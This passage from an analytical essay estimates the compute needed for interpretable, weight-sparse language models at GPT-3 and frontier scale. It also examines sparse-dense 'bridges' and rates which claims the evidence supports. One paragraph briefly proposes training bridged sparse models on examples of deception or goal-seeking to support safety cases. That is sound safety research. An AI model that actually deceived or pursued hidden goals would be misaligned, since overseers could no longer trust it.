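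How an interpretable model's multiplier changes with scale also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that mixtures of experts have a constant twofold advantage over dense transformers, but an advantage over LSTMs that grows with compute. An interpretable model's multiplier could likewise look stable against the GPT-2-style baselines in these studies while growing against the best models a frontier developer could train. This would happen if the interpretable model couldn't use some improvement that becomes more valuable with scale.

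### What an interpretable GPT-3 would take

Gao and colleagues want to build a series of interpretable models up to the capability of GPT-3 (released in 2020), a more modest target than the frontier. They think that sparse and dense transformers of different sizes may learn the same recurring circuits, in which case researchers would learn from the interpretable models what to look for in frontier models. In a forum post, they say they expect the work to matter mainly through a fully interpretable model of moderate size.

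GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. If the multiplier stayed at 100 to 1,000, an equivalent weight-sparse model would need $3 \times 10^{25}$ to $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. That is 6% to 60% of the estimate for Grok 4, which would be a lot of compute for a research model but within reach of the largest developers.

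GPT-3 is an inefficient baseline, though, because it trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Under the Chinchilla fit, a dense model with about 20 billion parameters could reach the same loss with about 1.1 trillion tokens and $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. If the multiplier is relative to efficient dense models, the estimate falls to between $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ and $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. This correction is rough because the fit comes from models trained on different text.

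A much bigger uncertainty is whether the multiplier stays constant. GPT-3 used at least 100,000 times as much compute as the dense models that match today's weight-sparse ones. In the near-worst case described earlier, where the multiplier grows with the square root of dense compute, it would rise about 400-fold over that range. A weight-sparse model that matches GPT-3 would then need at least $10^{28}$ operations, over 20 times as many as Grok 4. Better training methods could instead lower the multiplier.

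The estimate also assumes that the larger model would be as readable as the small ones. If it had as many nonzero weights as GPT-3 and kept 1 weight in 1,000, it would have 175 trillion weights in total. With current training methods, storing these weights and Adam's running averages at four bytes per number would take about 2.1 petabytes, the full memory of 26,000 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. If it instead had as many nonzero weights as the efficient 20-billion-parameter model, it would need about 3,000 GPUs. A team could save memory by keeping a larger fraction of the weights, but each neuron would then have more connections.

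Studying the finished model would also take a lot of compute, because the multiplier applies to inference. Running the model on one billion tokens would take between a tenth and all of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Finding circuits requires running a model many times, so the research could use a large share of the total budget.

### How much the multiplier could fall

Gao and colleagues argue that matrices with scattered zeros can never be as efficient to process as dense ones. As explained earlier, this limits the speed of each useful operation but doesn't mean the overall multiplier must stay at 100 or more.

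They hope to reduce the multiplier with the training and software improvements described earlier. One of these, expert sparsity, might help interpretability as well as speed, because a model that uses only some of its weights on each token may be able to have more nonzero weights before its computations start to overlap.

A tenfold improvement would reduce the compute needed for a GPT-3-level model to between $3 \times 10^{24}$ and $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, at most 6% of Grok 4's compute. But we can't predict the combined gain from separate improvements by multiplying their individual gains. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested individually, they measured a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, while multiplying the individual gains predicted 21.7-fold.

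Even if the compute multiplier stayed constant with scale, a weight-sparse frontier model would be impractical. Training one to match Grok 4 would take $5 \times 10^{28}$ to $5 \times 10^{29}$ operations. If frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a developer that put its whole budget into such a model would be three to four years behind the dense frontier. With a multiplier of 10, it would be about a year and a half behind.

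### Using a sparse model to explain a dense one

Developers could avoid this delay by continuing to deploy dense models and using sparse ones to explain them. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a weight-sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a "bridge" between the two before every attention layer and every feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that converts them back.

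Training rewards accurate conversions in both directions. It also rewards hybrids of the two models for making the same predictions as the original dense model. For example, a hybrid might process text with the dense model's first three layers, convert the activations, and finish with the sparse model. With 8 attention and feed-forward layers, there are 256 ways to choose which model supplies each layer, but for simplicity the researchers only used hybrids that switch once.

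They tested whether an edit to the sparse model could be carried over to the dense one. They first chose a channel in the sparse model that seemed to represent something specific, such as whether a string opened with a single or double quote. If the channel's activation is $a$ on the current prompt and $a'$ on a prompt with the other kind of quote, they changed the dense model's activations by

$$\Delta h = s\,(a' - a)\,v$$

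where $v$ is the direction that the bridge assigns to the channel in the dense model, and $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1.

On a prompt with a double-quoted string, this edit made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In another test, the model had to put a colon after `while True` but start a new line after `return True`. Editing a channel that tracks which kind of line the model is in made a colon more likely after `return True`, though the effect was weaker.

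These results show that the bridges can find useful directions in a dense model. They are much weaker evidence that the two models compute their answers in the same way. A direction that represents the type of quote could change the dense model's answer even if the two models used different algorithms. The researchers also tested only two simple tasks in one four-layer dense model, using a different sparse model for each task and channels they picked by hand.

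Bridges also do not remove the need for extra compute. A sparse model that reproduced everything a frontier model does would presumably have to be about as capable, so it would still need the full compute multiplier. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important range of text, such as examples of deception, refusal or goal-seeking. They say this could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

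For the sparse model's training to stay below 1% of Grok 4's compute at a multiplier of 1,000, the task would have to be narrow enough for a dense model to learn with $5 \times 10^{21}$ operations. On the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a dense model with about 6 billion parameters. The bridges might reduce the compute the sparse model needs because it can learn from the dense model's activations as well as from text.

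Many tasks may fit within that budget, but a narrow set of prompts doesn't guarantee narrow computation. A model that deceives someone may draw on its general knowledge of language, people and the situation. The explanation could also fail on prompts outside the training set, as many of Drori's pronoun circuits did when both names had the same gender. This would be a serious problem for a safety case, which has to cover situations nobody anticipated. Gao and colleagues propose the narrow approach as future work but don't test it.

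### What loss doesn't measure

Even with a perfect forecast of loss, we wouldn't know whether a large model would be interpretable. Gao and colleagues expect their method to produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour, which people might need automated tools to understand. They also say that capable models might do some tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, sparsity could separate a model's parts without making the whole model understandable.

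Current designs may also have too few features for a frontier model. Steerling-8B has about 135,000 labelled and discovered concepts. Mack and colleagues cite a report of up to 34 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The second count is about 250 times as large, though the two don't measure the same thing. Madsen and colleagues say their concept module would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters, but a much larger concept library would raise that share.

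The comparisons also leave out post-training, the training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, that developers use to make models follow instructions and reason through problems. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. We don't know whether post-training would benefit interpretable and dense models with the same loss equally, or whether features would keep their meanings. Madsen and colleagues did post-train Steerling-8B, but they had no dense counterpart with which to compare the benefit.

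Reinforcement learning also makes compute per token more important, because the model has to generate large amounts of text during training. This is bad for weight-sparse models, which need 100 to 1,000 times the compute for inference. The ParityTransformer might do comparatively well because most of its extra compute goes into pretraining on more tokens.

Long tasks could magnify differences that barely affect average loss. If a model completes each step correctly 99% of the time, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. At 98% per step, the chance is 13%. Real models can notice and correct mistakes, so this calculation is too simple, but it shows why similar losses don't guarantee similar performance on long tasks. None of the architectures compared here has been tested against a dense model on such tasks.

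### Which claims the evidence supports

| Claim | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme weight sparsity takes far more compute than dense training on current hardware | Supported | GPUs multiply by scattered zeros, and current training methods need dense gradients |
| Pretraining a weight-sparse frontier model is impractical with current methods | Supported | Even a constant multiplier of 100 implies 100 times the compute of the largest known run |
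| The extra computation from a fixed-size interpretable component becomes relatively smaller as models grow | Supported | This follows from the arithmetic, provided the component really stays the same size |
| Sparse bottlenecks take less compute than extreme weight sparsity | Weakly supported | The reported gap is large, but the studies used different text, baselines and measures of interpretability |
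| A weight-sparse model at GPT-3's level would take 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ operations | Weakly supported | The arithmetic is simple, but nobody has shown that the multiplier stays constant over the required range |
| Bridges can help explain dense models | Weakly supported | Edits carried over in two simple tests on one small dense model |
| Interpretability has a small, fixed cost at every scale | Unsupported | The main evidence covers only the last stage of a network, over a narrow range of compute |
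| The cost must grow until interpretable frontier models become impossible | Unsupported | The argument depends on theoretical limits that real models may not reach, and designs can change |
| A frontier-scale sparse model would be as readable as today's small ones | Unsupported | Nobody has tested this, and larger models may need far more features and larger circuits |
| An interpretable model with the same loss as a dense one would be equally capable after post-training | Unsupported | The loss comparisons don't include matched post-training or long tasks |
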